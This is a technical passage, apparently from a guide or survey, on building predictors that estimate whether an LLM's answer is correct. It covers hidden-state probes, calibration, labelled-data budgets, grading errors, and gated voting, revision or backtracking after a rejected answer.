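LiLaVe beat both low-compute baselines on all five sets, even though Piotrowski and colleagues chose the number of tokens that gave the token-probability baseline its best result on each set. The DeepSeek verifier did better than LiLaVe on three of them. It had far more training data, but that data came from another generator. LiLaVe was trained on Llama's own answers to the same or closely related kinds of problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether hidden states or text are the better input.

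The difference in speed is clearer. Once the hidden states were available, LiLaVe scored 1,319 answers in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop processor, or under 3 milliseconds each. A language-model verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU, or about 0.9 seconds each. If we include the time to generate the answers, LiLaVe saves at most about half the total time compared with a language-model verifier the same size as the generator.

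LiLaVe transferred unevenly between kinds of problem. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on competition problems and 0.87 on linear equations when trained on GSM8K. Its AUROC on linear equations fell to 0.53, close to chance, when it was trained on competition problems instead.

The hidden states can come from a model other than the generator. Piotrowski and colleagues ran Llama over answers written by Phi-3.5-mini and applied Llama's LiLaVe classifier to the resulting states. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 over the five sets, against 0.78 to 0.96 with Phi's own hidden states and classifier. The method can therefore be used with closed generators, but it requires running an open model over each answer.

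Simpler probes can work too. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They scored each new answer by projecting its hidden state onto that average, which takes one dot product. This score had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probabilities. Directions computed from science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its earlier claims need particular caution.

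Some probes predict correctness before the answer is complete. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy from activations at the first output token. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), the probe's Brier score improved from 0.157 with Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 with Qwen3-14B. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. But it also tends to fall when a generator is nearly always right, so the improvement may not mean that the larger model's activations carry more information about correctness.

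Predictions made early in the reasoning may reflect the difficulty of the question more than the quality of the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A system that retries needs to make that distinction within a question, which an AUROC computed over many different questions doesn't measure.

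### A regression on token probabilities or text features

Logistic regression multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss. The inputs might be the average token probability, the length of the answer, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. The regression takes almost no time, though computing an embedding requires one pass of the embedding model. Token probabilities are available only if the generator reports them, but length and embeddings can be computed from the text alone.

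Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden states add to a strong predictor of this kind. They fitted separate regressions to the chosen answer, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals that included token scores and agreement among repeated answers, and combined the results with another regression. They then added a hidden-state score and measured the change in AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

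On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included more of the response text. On a task that required the models to recall identifiers from security catalogues, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen on that task, which left little room for improvement. The task counted an answer as wrong only if it contained a nonexistent identifier, so it mostly tested whether the predictor could recognise invented identifiers.

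These results make regression a sensible baseline for any more complex predictor. However, the version that Li and colleagues tested takes extra compute, because measuring agreement requires the generator to answer each question several times.

Text features can also reveal doubt that is missing from a model's final judgement. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including closed ones, whether they could answer specific questions. A logistic regression on surface features of the models' reasoning about their confidence beat their yes-or-no judgements on three of six benchmarks.

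### A prompted judgement with a calibrated output

The last design gives a language model the question and answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is either the probability the model assigns to "yes" or a percentage that it states. If the judge is a separate model, the system needs only the generator's text. The judge needs no training, but its score usually needs calibration, which means using labeled answers to fit a curve from the raw score to the observed share of right answers. If answers scored 0.95 are right 75% of the time, the curve maps 0.95 to 0.75.

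Labelled answers can also go into the predictor's prompt. Xiao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to judge answers from Llama-3.1-8B after showing it the five most similar past answers with their labels. The AUROC rose from 0.833 without these examples to 0.862, and the calibration error fell from 0.161 to 0.103. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit. The GCM had a higher AUROC, 0.890, and took about 0.125 seconds per answer, compared with about 2.6 seconds for the prompted model, which wrote out its reasoning.

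A prompted judge can also question the generator. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answer with a list of small claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 then accepted the defence, rejected it or challenged one of the claims. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the system counted an answer as reliable if Haiku accepted it and Sonnet had not changed it. It counted 77% of the answers as reliable, and 84.2% of those were right. Accuracy on the rest was about 30 percentage points lower.

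These figures imply a true-accept rate β of about 0.84 and a false-accept rate α of just over 0.5. The procedure took about three model calls per question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the difference between accepted and rejected answers disappeared or reversed for weaker pairs of models. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lacked the necessary subject knowledge, which calibration cannot supply.

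### Whether a model has privileged knowledge of its own correctness

The generator would have an advantage in checking its own answers if its activations contained information about their correctness that no other model could obtain. Researchers call such information privileged knowledge, and they test for it by comparing a model's predictions about its own answers with another model's predictions about the same answers.

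Xiao and colleagues found little sign that a model has an advantage in predicting its own correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. On Llama's answers, Qwen had an AUROC of 0.875 and Llama 0.788. Qwen was the stronger model on these questions, and this mattered more than which model had written the answer. When the predictors saw only the questions, the difference almost disappeared, with 0.753 for Qwen and 0.747 for Llama. On Qwen's results, Qwen did slightly better than Llama, with 0.763 against 0.732.

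Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.819 to 0.844 on the answers of four other models and 0.794 on its own answers. This is probably because a model that lacks the fact needed to answer a question also lacks it when checking the answer.

Moran and Whiting reached a similar conclusion about models' stated confidence. When one model predicted that it could answer a question and another predicted that it could not, the confident model was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for the models' overall accuracy. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but there the reasoning models had tried to solve the problem when asked about their confidence. These results cover only stated confidence, so they do not rule out useful information in the activations.

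The best evidence for privileged knowledge comes from *Masked by Consensus* by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026). They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using hidden states from the question alone, taken from either that model or another. On complete test sets, the model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success would usually predict the other's too.

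Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, a model's own hidden states gave a higher AUROC than the best outside source. The advantage, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034 for the three smaller models. The model's own hidden states gave no advantage on mathematics. This fits the idea that what a model remembers is specific to that model, while any capable model can tell how difficult a mathematics problem is.

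Other results show that hidden states or self-assessment can be useful, but not that they contain information unavailable to other models. Li and colleagues found gains from hidden states, but did not test whether another model's hidden states would give the same gains. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues found that their self-assessing models outperformed separate probes and adapters on mathematics, with a macro F1 of 0.84 to 0.85 against 0.62 to 0.73, but they did not train an outside model in the same way.

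The generator's own hidden states may help a little on factual questions, and they take little extra compute to use when they are available. For most systems, the predictor's knowledge of the subject and its training on past answers matter more than whether it is the same model as the generator.

### Matching the predictor to the system

The choice of predictor depends partly on answer length. A long answer gives a text predictor reasoning and phrasing to use, but takes longer to process. LiLaVe uses only the last 16 tokens, so its scoring time does not grow with answer length. For a short answer such as a name, a text predictor has to rely mainly on its own knowledge, so it is better to use a larger predictor or add signals from the generator.

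The following choices are starting points to compare on the system's own questions. The times are rough and depend on the hardware.

| Generator | Number of generators | Answers | Time available per check | Predictor to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | One | Long | Milliseconds | Classifier on the hidden states of the last tokens |
| Open | One | Short | Milliseconds | Hidden-state classifier combined with token probabilities |
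| Closed | One | Short | Milliseconds | Logistic regression on token probabilities, if available, and text features |
| Closed | One | Long | Tenths of a second | Small language model fine-tuned on questions and answers |
| Open or closed | Many | Short or long | Tenths of a second | Larger language model fine-tuned on answers from all the generators, with their names |
| Open or closed | One or many, with few labelled answers | Short or long | Seconds | Prompted model with strong knowledge of the subject, followed by calibration |

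## Collecting the labelled answers it learns from

Every predictor described so far needs past answers labelled right or wrong. Even a prompted judge needs some, because developers have to calibrate its score and measure how many wrong answers it accepts. Collecting and using the labels takes five steps.

1. Draw questions from those that users ask, and remove duplicates.
2. Run the deployed generator on them with its deployed prompt and sampling settings.
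3. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
4. Divide the questions into a training set, a calibration set and a test set.
5. Train the predictor on the training set. Use the calibration set to turn its scores into probabilities and to choose the threshold, then measure α and β on the test set.

Xiao and colleagues split each generator's graded answers into about 10,000 for training (70%), 700 for calibration (5%) and 3,500 for testing (25%).

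All answers to one question should go into the same set. Otherwise the predictor may do well on the test set by remembering questions. Zhang and colleagues kept duplicates together and removed training questions that also appeared in their test data. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) went further in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* and allowed no person, place or other entity to appear in both their development and test questions.

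### Which answers to sample

The calibration and test sets should match the deployed settings closely, but the training set can be more varied. Piotrowski and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's answers at one sampling temperature and tested them at another. AUROC on school mathematics answers generated at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, was 0.742 after training at temperature 0 and 0.790 after training at 0.6. They suggest that higher temperatures help because the answers vary more, so the same question gets both right and wrong answers. The temperature-0.6 training set also had eight answers per question instead of one, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

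A system that retries rejected answers particularly needs training data with both right and wrong answers to the same question. Without them, the predictor may learn only which questions are hard. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the generator's answers with incorrect ones and keeping the original labels, so the predictor could learn only which questions the generator tended to get wrong. It still did about as well as a small hidden-state classifier trained on the real answers, though much worse than the same predictor trained on the real answers.

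Answer length is another shortcut the predictor can learn. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs. Comparing a new predictor with such a rule takes a few minutes.

If retries use a different prompt or a higher temperature, the training data should include answers produced that way, because the predictor will have to score them. People who handle rejected questions can also supply labels. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar) uses such labels to update its system's thresholds during operation. But these labels cover only questions on which the system abstained, so developers also need to grade a random sample of accepted answers, some of which may be wrong.

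### Balancing right and wrong answers

A generator that is right 90% of the time produces nine right answers for every wrong one. Developers can give wrong answers more weight in the loss, or discard some of the right ones. Either choice changes what the score means. If each wrong answer counts w times as much as a right one, the correction is:

true odds of being right = odds given by the score × w

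With w = 9, an answer that is 90% likely to be right gets a score of about 0.5. Multiplying that score's odds of 1 to 1 by 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, which is a 90% probability.

Calibrating on a set with natural proportions makes this correction automatically, so developers should not rebalance the calibration or test sets. The training set may not need rebalancing either. Xiao and colleagues trained on the generators' unaltered records and got calibration errors below 0.04 on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues only ensured that the fitting and development portions had the same share of right answers.

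### Grading errors

The cheapest grader is a program that compares each answer with a reference answer. It works well for numbers but tends to reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 TriviaQA cases in which their system had apparently been confident and wrong. In 62, the answer was acceptable but the grader had marked it wrong. On HotpotQA, the share was 34%.

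Tests and exact checks can also mislabel answers. Piotrowski and colleagues graded mathematics solutions by the final answer alone, which accepts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, though they describe this as rare. For database queries, Xiao and colleagues required an exact match with the reference query, which can reject a different query that returns the same result.

A language model given the reference answer can recognise other wordings of it. Zhang and colleagues compared such judges with human graders on 300 outputs. Their chosen judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the humans on 91% of them. It marked 25 right answers as wrong or as abstentions, and accepted one output that the humans had not. Four other judges, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the humans on 92% to 95% of the outputs, but each accepted between 8 and 21 that the humans had not.

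A judge without reference answers has to rely on its own training in the subject. If it makes the same errors as the generator, it labels them as right, and the predictor learns to accept them. The test set doesn't reveal the problem because its labels contain the same errors. Human grading avoids this if the graders know the subject, but it is expensive, so developers often use it only to check a sample of automatic labels.

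Grading errors affect training less if they are random. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of right answers at random and never accepts a wrong one. A predictor that fits these labels perfectly gives every answer 90% of the score it should have, so the ranking stays the same. But real graders tend to make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly, such as rejecting unusual wording, and the predictor learns to repeat them.

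Even random errors can distort the test results badly. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the predictor accepts 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. A grader that marks 5% of the right answers as wrong adds 45 answers to the 100 that really are wrong. The predictor accepts about 41 of the 45 and 5 of the 100. The measured false-accept rate is therefore about 46 out of 145, or 31%, when the real rate is 5%.

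The remedy is to recheck by hand the answers that the grader rejected but the predictor accepted. This example has about 46 such answers, and most are right. Rechecking them doesn't find wrong answers that the grader marked as right; that requires checking a random sample of the answers that both accepted.

### How many labels each method needs

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how much the predictor has to learn. At the low end, Fanconi and van der Schaar fit a Bayesian logistic regression to a single number, the probability that a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports learning curves, which show how performance changes with the amount of training data, for classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports them for DeBERTa, a small language model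 fine-tuned to recognise hallucinated text. The table compares their label counts with those of four other predictors. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier catches most hallucinations and raises few false alarms.

| Predictor | Source | Graded answers | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Regression on one score | Fanconi and van der Schaar | 100 | Calibrated probabilities for routing |
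| Two hidden-state classifiers | *PARALLAX* | 250 | Near their best performance |
| A third hidden-state classifier | *PARALLAX* | Below 500 | Not reliably better than chance |
| LiLaVe, on hidden states | Piotrowski and colleagues | 5,000, from 1,000 questions | AUROC of 0.78 to 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Kapoor and colleagues | 1,000 | Better than untrained methods |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection* | 2,100 | F1 of 0.01 |
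| | | 5,300 | F1 of 0.70 |
| | | 21,000 | F1 of 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, one generator | Xiao and colleagues | About 10,000 | Average AUROC of 0.825 |

A regression on one score only fits a slope and an intercept. A hidden-state classifier starts from features that the generator has already computed, while a fine-tuned text classifier has to learn how to compare an answer with its question. One such text classifier, DeBERTa, detected almost no hallucinations when trained on 2,100 examples, so a developer who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the method didn't work.

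In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tried training sets of 200 to 20,000 graded answers. They found that 1,000 were almost as useful as 20,000, with smaller gains after about 5,000. This doesn't hold for every predictor. In later results, DeBERTa's F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.95 when its training set doubled to 21,000.

An early plateau can also mean that the method is too simple to benefit from more data. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong and colleagues found that their single direction in the hidden states stopped improving at about 50 labelled examples. Its AUROC was only 0.693.

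### The shortage of wrong answers

These budgets count all graded answers, but wrong answers are scarcer than right ones. Gemma3-27B answered 78.8% of the MMLU questions correctly, so 10,000 of its answers include about 2,100 wrong ones. A generator that is right 98% of the time would produce only 200 wrong answers in 10,000.

The shortage is worse in testing, because only wrong answers provide information about the false-accept rate. The number of wrong answers needed to measure α to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

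n = 1.96² × α(1 − α) / d²

Estimating a rate of 5% with a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires a sample of about 456. The number of answers to grade depends on how often the generator is wrong.

| Generator's accuracy | Answers to grade for 456 wrong ones |
|---:|---:|
| 70% | 1,520 |
| 90% | 4,560 |
| 95% | 9,120 |
| 99% | 45,600 |

With only 100 wrong answers, the margin is about 4 points, so if the measured rate is 5%, the real rate could easily be 1% or 9%. Higher rates need more data for the same margin. At an α of 35%, as in the first worked example, n is about 2,180.

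Apparent differences between methods can also disappear with more test questions. Asaria and colleagues saw a gap between two methods with 250 questions, but not with 700.

Developers who don't need α itself can do less grading. To measure a risk of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, they can grade 456 accepted answers, however accurate the generator is. But this gives the risk only at the current threshold and for the current mix of questions. Predicting what happens when the system retries hard questions requires α.

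Developers can also produce more wrong answers by sampling several answers to each question or by choosing harder questions. Both methods are more useful for training than for testing. Ten wrong answers to one question tend to be similar, so they provide less information than wrong answers to ten different questions. The predictor may also accept a different share of wrong answers on harder questions. The test set should therefore remain a random sample of real questions, even if most of its answers are right.

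### New kinds of question

A predictor can become unreliable when users start asking about something new. Kamath and colleagues took a question-answering model trained on SQuAD, tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, and measured how many questions it could answer while staying 80% accurate.

| Gate | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% |
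| Predictor trained on SQuAD answers | 53.7% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% |

The model's own probability did poorly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a probability of about 0.6, the model was right roughly 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets, so no single threshold suited both. When the test questions all came from one source, the trained predictor had almost no advantage over the model's own probability.

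Both predictors had the same number of labelled answers, so the improvement from 53.7% to 56.1% came from the greater variety of those answers. The third dataset was never the one used in the test. It helped most when it resembled the test questions, as with TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use passages from web pages. None of the other datasets helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

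Later predictors work better on new subjects. Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned model did about equally well across the main subject areas of MMLU, although its training data contained almost no social science. Transferring to a new answer format was harder, especially from multiple-choice to open-ended answers. A classifier using unmodified hidden states did not transfer well in that direction.

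Xiao and colleagues' predictor kept its ranking ability on a new dataset but lost its calibration, which they restored with about 700 new labels. Another option is to add the new dataset to the training data. A predictor trained on both MMLU and TriviaQA ranked Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers slightly better than one trained only on TriviaQA (AUROC of 0.910 against 0.905), but its calibration error was higher (0.046 against 0.029).

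Labels from the new domain may be more useful for improving the generator than for training the predictor. Kamath and colleagues found that training the answering model on 2,000 questions from the test domain gave a better risk-coverage curve than training a predictor on them. Training the generator this way requires reference answers, since a label of "wrong" doesn't provide the right answer.

### After the generator changes

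Developers often retrain generators, and each update changes both the mistakes a generator makes and its uncertainty scores. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured this by training three models with reinforcement learning to answer factual questions more accurately. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points on every combination of model and dataset, but the uncertainty scores often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest declines, which were often substantial for token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy. Most changes were modest for the two Qwen models.

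A hidden-state predictor remained comparatively stable when it was refitted to each retrained model, which is a good reason to budget for new labels with each release. Because the predictor was refitted every time, the result doesn't show how well the old one would have worked on the new model.

Other studies compare old and refitted probes, though on tasks other than answer correctness. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probes read information about the current context from a model's hidden states while the model trained on a coding task. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), retraining safety and privacy classifiers on the updated model restored most of the performance they lost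 in the update, which suggests that the information was still in the hidden states but had moved to a different direction.

After the underlying model is updated, an old threshold can stop giving the same error rate even when the predictor still separates the two classes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes this for probes that detect unwanted content. One check compares how many stored negative examples reach the threshold before and after the update. It flagged 94% of the cases that the update had damaged and cleared 89% of the others.

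Developers can check a correctness predictor in a similar way without grading new answers, because an old answer is still right or wrong whichever model processes it. They can run the new generator over stored wrong answers, score the resulting hidden states and count how many now pass. If the number has changed a lot, they need to reset the threshold. But the stored answers don't include the new generator's own mistakes, so developers still need to grade some new ones. A predictor that reads only text avoids the change in hidden states, and the general predictor from Xiao and colleagues worked even on generators that weren't in its training data.

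### Doing without labels

Labels are expensive, so developers may prefer to use a generator's own uncertainty instead. In August 2026, Asaria and colleagues compared the two approaches on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model to output "I'm not sure" on questions where the model's average token log-probability had been low, and another to do so on questions the model had answered wrongly, which required labels. They then compared the two versions' error rates on 700 factual questions at roughly equal coverage.

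Asaria and colleagues found no detectable difference between fine-tuning with and without labels on any model. For Llama-3.1-8B, 44.5% of the returned answers were wrong before fine-tuning, compared with 16.4% after fine-tuning without labels and 14.9% with them. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 57.9% before fine-tuning, 17.9% without labels and 20.8% with them. They note that this doesn't prove the methods are equally good.

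The experiment also did not test whether labels would improve a separate correctness predictor that scores finished answers. Its labelled version learned when to abstain.

The main weakness of the label-free method is that it misses confident errors. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were wrong answers whose confidence was too high for the signal to flag. This figure must come from a much looser threshold than the one used in the matched comparison, where the label-free models answered at most 38% of the questions.

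A second model can catch some confident errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) run another model over the generator's answer in one pass, without generating any text, and record the probability it assigns to each token. Their score is the answer's perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so less likely answers score higher. For example, if the second model assigns probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the two words of "Upton Sinclair", the perplexity is 3.3, whereas probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95 for "Sinclair Lewis" give a perplexity of 1.1.

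On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. The largest gain in the selected results was for answers from OLMo-7B, where the model's own uncertainty was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.503, and perplexity under Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.896. The second model didn't need to be much stronger than the generator on these questions.

Results were weaker on GSM8K and TriviaQA. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the selected model pairs had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70. On TriviaQA, the generator's own uncertainty was sometimes a better predictor than perplexity under another model. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the generator's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.688 for perplexity under Qwen2.5-7B.

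Disagreement also can't reveal an error that both models make. If both have learned that Upton Sinclair won the prize, the second model will assign that answer a high probability. Such shared errors may be common, since Ashuach and colleagues found that their models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. A correct answer in unusual words can also look like an error, because its tokens are improbable.

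Developers can't tell from either signal alone which threshold gives an acceptable risk, so they still need some graded answers to choose and test one. About 100 graded answers may be enough to fit a regression that turns either signal into a probability, but measuring a low false-accept rate requires as many wrong answers as it does for a trained predictor.

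## Choosing what the second attempt does

After a rejection, a useful second attempt needs either some randomness or a different input. At temperature 0, the generator always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from occasional numerical differences between runs, and the predictor gives it the same low score.

### Ways to make the new attempt differ

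The simplest change is to sample at a higher temperature, so that the generator sometimes picks less probable tokens. A single answer sampled this way is often less accurate than the answer at temperature 0, especially on reasoning problems. Drawing several samples and taking a majority vote can make up for this when answers are easy to match, such as numbers. But if the generator has wrongly learned that Upton Sinclair won the 1930 Nobel Prize, most samples will repeat the mistake and the majority vote will select it.

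Revision changes the prompt instead. The system gives the generator its rejected answer and asks for another, which can produce a different result even at temperature 0. The system can also add a critique that identifies the error, but even a precise critique doesn't always help. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a case in *Physics of Language Models* in which GPT-4o could still respond that its solution was correct after they told it which line contained the mistake.

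Retrieval and tools bring in information from outside the generator. A search can find the list of Nobel laureates, and a calculator can return an exact product. They are the best choice when the generator lacks a fact, because drawing more samples or reviewing the old answer can't supply it.

In a long solution, the system can also keep the steps before the error. If the error is in step six of ten, the generator can continue from the end of step five. The system can also rescore stored candidates or paraphrase the question, as Varshney and Baral did.

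### Voting only after a low score

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues used their hidden-state predictor, LiLaVe, to decide which questions deserve a vote. Their method, conditional majority voting, works as follows.

1. The generator answers once at temperature 0.
2. LiLaVe scores the answer, and the system returns it if the score is above the threshold.
3. Otherwise, the generator writes n more answers at temperature 1, and the system returns the most common one.

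The number of answers generated depends on n and on the share of answers rejected. If the gate rejects 300 of 1,000 answers and n is 16, the generator writes 1,000 + 300 × 16 = 5,800 answers, compared with 16,000 if every question gets a 16-way vote.

Piotrowski and colleagues tried values of n from 1 to 256 with Llama-3.1-8B, on linear equations and on GSM-Symbolic's school word problems. They compared conditional voting with ordinary voting at the same total budget of generated answers. Conditional voting was more accurate over a wide range of budgets, particularly smaller ones. The best combination of threshold and n depended on the budget, so developers have to tune the two together.

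Some of the conditional method's advantage at small budgets may come from temperature rather than the gate. The method generates its first answer at temperature 0, while ordinary voting needs a higher temperature to get varied answers, and the higher temperature makes each answer less reliable.

LiLaVe's score could also set the number of votes. In early experiments, the lower the score of the first answer, the more the later samples disagreed with one another. A system could therefore draw a few extra samples after a score just below the threshold and many after a very low one.

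### Revising only after a low score

Piotrowski and colleagues tested revision in the same way and called it conditional self-correction. The generator answers at temperature 0. If LiLaVe's score is below the threshold, they prompt the generator again, saying that its solution "contains mistakes and the answer is incorrect" and asking for a new one.

Using this prompt on every answer reduced accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points across four sets of mathematics problems. Using it only on low-scoring answers improved accuracy on all four. The gains were significant on linear equations and on word problems with two extra clauses, and smaller on the other two sets. Revising every answer means generating two per question, while a gate that rejects 30% requires 1.3 on average.

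The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the problems. These thresholds were picked in hindsight, so one chosen in advance would probably gain less. The large loss from revising every answer also comes partly from the prompt, which describes the generator's answer as wrong even when it is right.

A gate helps because revision has two effects. It repairs some wrong answers, at a rate r, and damages some right ones, at a rate d:

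change in right answers = r × (wrong answers revised) − d × (right answers revised)

If r is 20% and d is 15%, revising all 1,000 answers in the first worked example, of which 700 were right, repairs 60 and damages 105, a net loss of 45. The gate in that example rejected 194 wrong answers and 96 right ones. Revising only these repairs about 39 and damages about 14, a net gain of about 24. The generator is no better at revision in the second case, but the gate keeps most of the right answers from being revised.

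*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about unguided revision. In *Beyond Introspection* (2025), Yang, Zeng and colleagues followed Huang's procedure with GPT-4 on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and overall accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.4%. Most of the drop came from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, where accuracy went from 83.5% to 74.6%. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.0% on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to.

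GPT-4 then tried again whenever the separate Flan-T5 predictor rejected its answer. Each retry prompt included GPT-4's earlier answers and reasoning, and the system abstained if it ran out of attempts. Accuracy rose to 87.9%, even though abstentions counted as wrong.

With Llama3-8B as the generator, accuracy rose much more, from 72.5% to 81.8%. But Llama fine-tuned on the same amount of data reached 79.8% without retries, so most of this gain did not require a second attempt. Multiple-choice questions also make retries easier, because a rejection leaves far fewer alternatives than it does for a free-text answer. WinoGrande offers only two options, so a rejection effectively leaves one, and Llama's accuracy there rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

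More recent results show that revising every answer doesn't always do harm. In February 2026, Sun's *Reinforcement Inference* tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 exam questions with ten options each. Answers were rejected based on an uncertainty score computed from the probabilities of the ten options. After a rejection, the generator received its previous answer and an instruction to discard it and solve the problem again. The prompt included a statement that the model had been uncertain, but not that it had been wrong.

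| Questions asked again | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60.72% | 1.00 |
| Uncertain ones only | 84.03% | 1.61 |
| All | 84.35% | 2.00 |

Here the gate saved computation but did not improve accuracy. The gain of more than 23 points probably reflects a poor first attempt more than the benefit of revision, because the model's first answers were right on only 14% of the history questions and 16% of the law questions, where guessing would get 10%. GPT-4o, a much older model, had scored 70% on the history questions.

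Gains were much smaller when the first attempt was better. Three other models improved by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and on an easier exam set DeepSeek went from 91.13% to 91.18%. Huang's warning therefore no longer holds for every model and prompt, but developers should measure the damage rate for their own generator before revising answers without a gate.

### Returning to the step that failed

Revising or resampling a whole solution discards its correct steps along with the mistake. Ye and colleagues tried keeping the correct steps, using a language model trained on synthetic school mathematics. A small classifier on the model's hidden states checked each sentence of the solution. If it detected an error, the system deleted the sentence and sampled a new one, up to ten times per solution.

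On one set of hard problems, retrying raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. The classifier was 99% accurate overall but detected only about 60% of the model's mistakes. With a perfect detector the gain was much larger, so missed mistakes were the main limit. Training a model from the start on solutions that contained errors followed by corrections raised accuracy to about 95% without a detector.

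Restarting where an error becomes visible may be too late to fix it. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this with a small model that completes strings of nested brackets. They stopped the model just before a known mistake, deleted some of the preceding tokens and let it continue.

| Tokens deleted | Correct completions |
|---:|---:|
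| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

They suggest that an unusual beginning leads the model into errors, so rewriting more of the beginning gives it a better chance.

Botta and colleagues then used a trained verifier to decide when CodeLlama, a code-writing model, should back up by four tokens while writing test cases for a simple function. The share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct was 71.4% with the trained verifier, 66.3% with one that gave random scores and 66.0% with no backing up. This suggests that backing up helps only in the right places, although the standard errors, between 1 and 4 points, leave some doubt. Because the system could back up only four times, it did better when it did so only for likely errors. Lowering the score threshold for backing up from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the share from 67.6% to 71.4%.

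In *LATTS*, Uscidda, Trager and colleagues (2025) accept or reject each step of a mathematical solution using a process reward model, a verifier that scores individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. In one example, the generator must add 2, 5/3 and 1. Its first two attempts both give 12/3 and score 0.11 and 0.06. The third gives the correct sum, 14/3, and is accepted with a score of 0.95.

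If a share a of candidate steps is acceptable to the verifier, the generator needs 1/a tries on average, so difficult steps automatically get more computation. The system allows 32 tries at a step. If the verifier rejects them all, the system can use one of four fallbacks:

- **Stop** and return "I don't know".
- **Keep the best candidate**, meaning the rejected step with the highest score, and continue from it.
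- **Back up** by deleting the previous step and writing it again.
- **Restart** the solution from the beginning.

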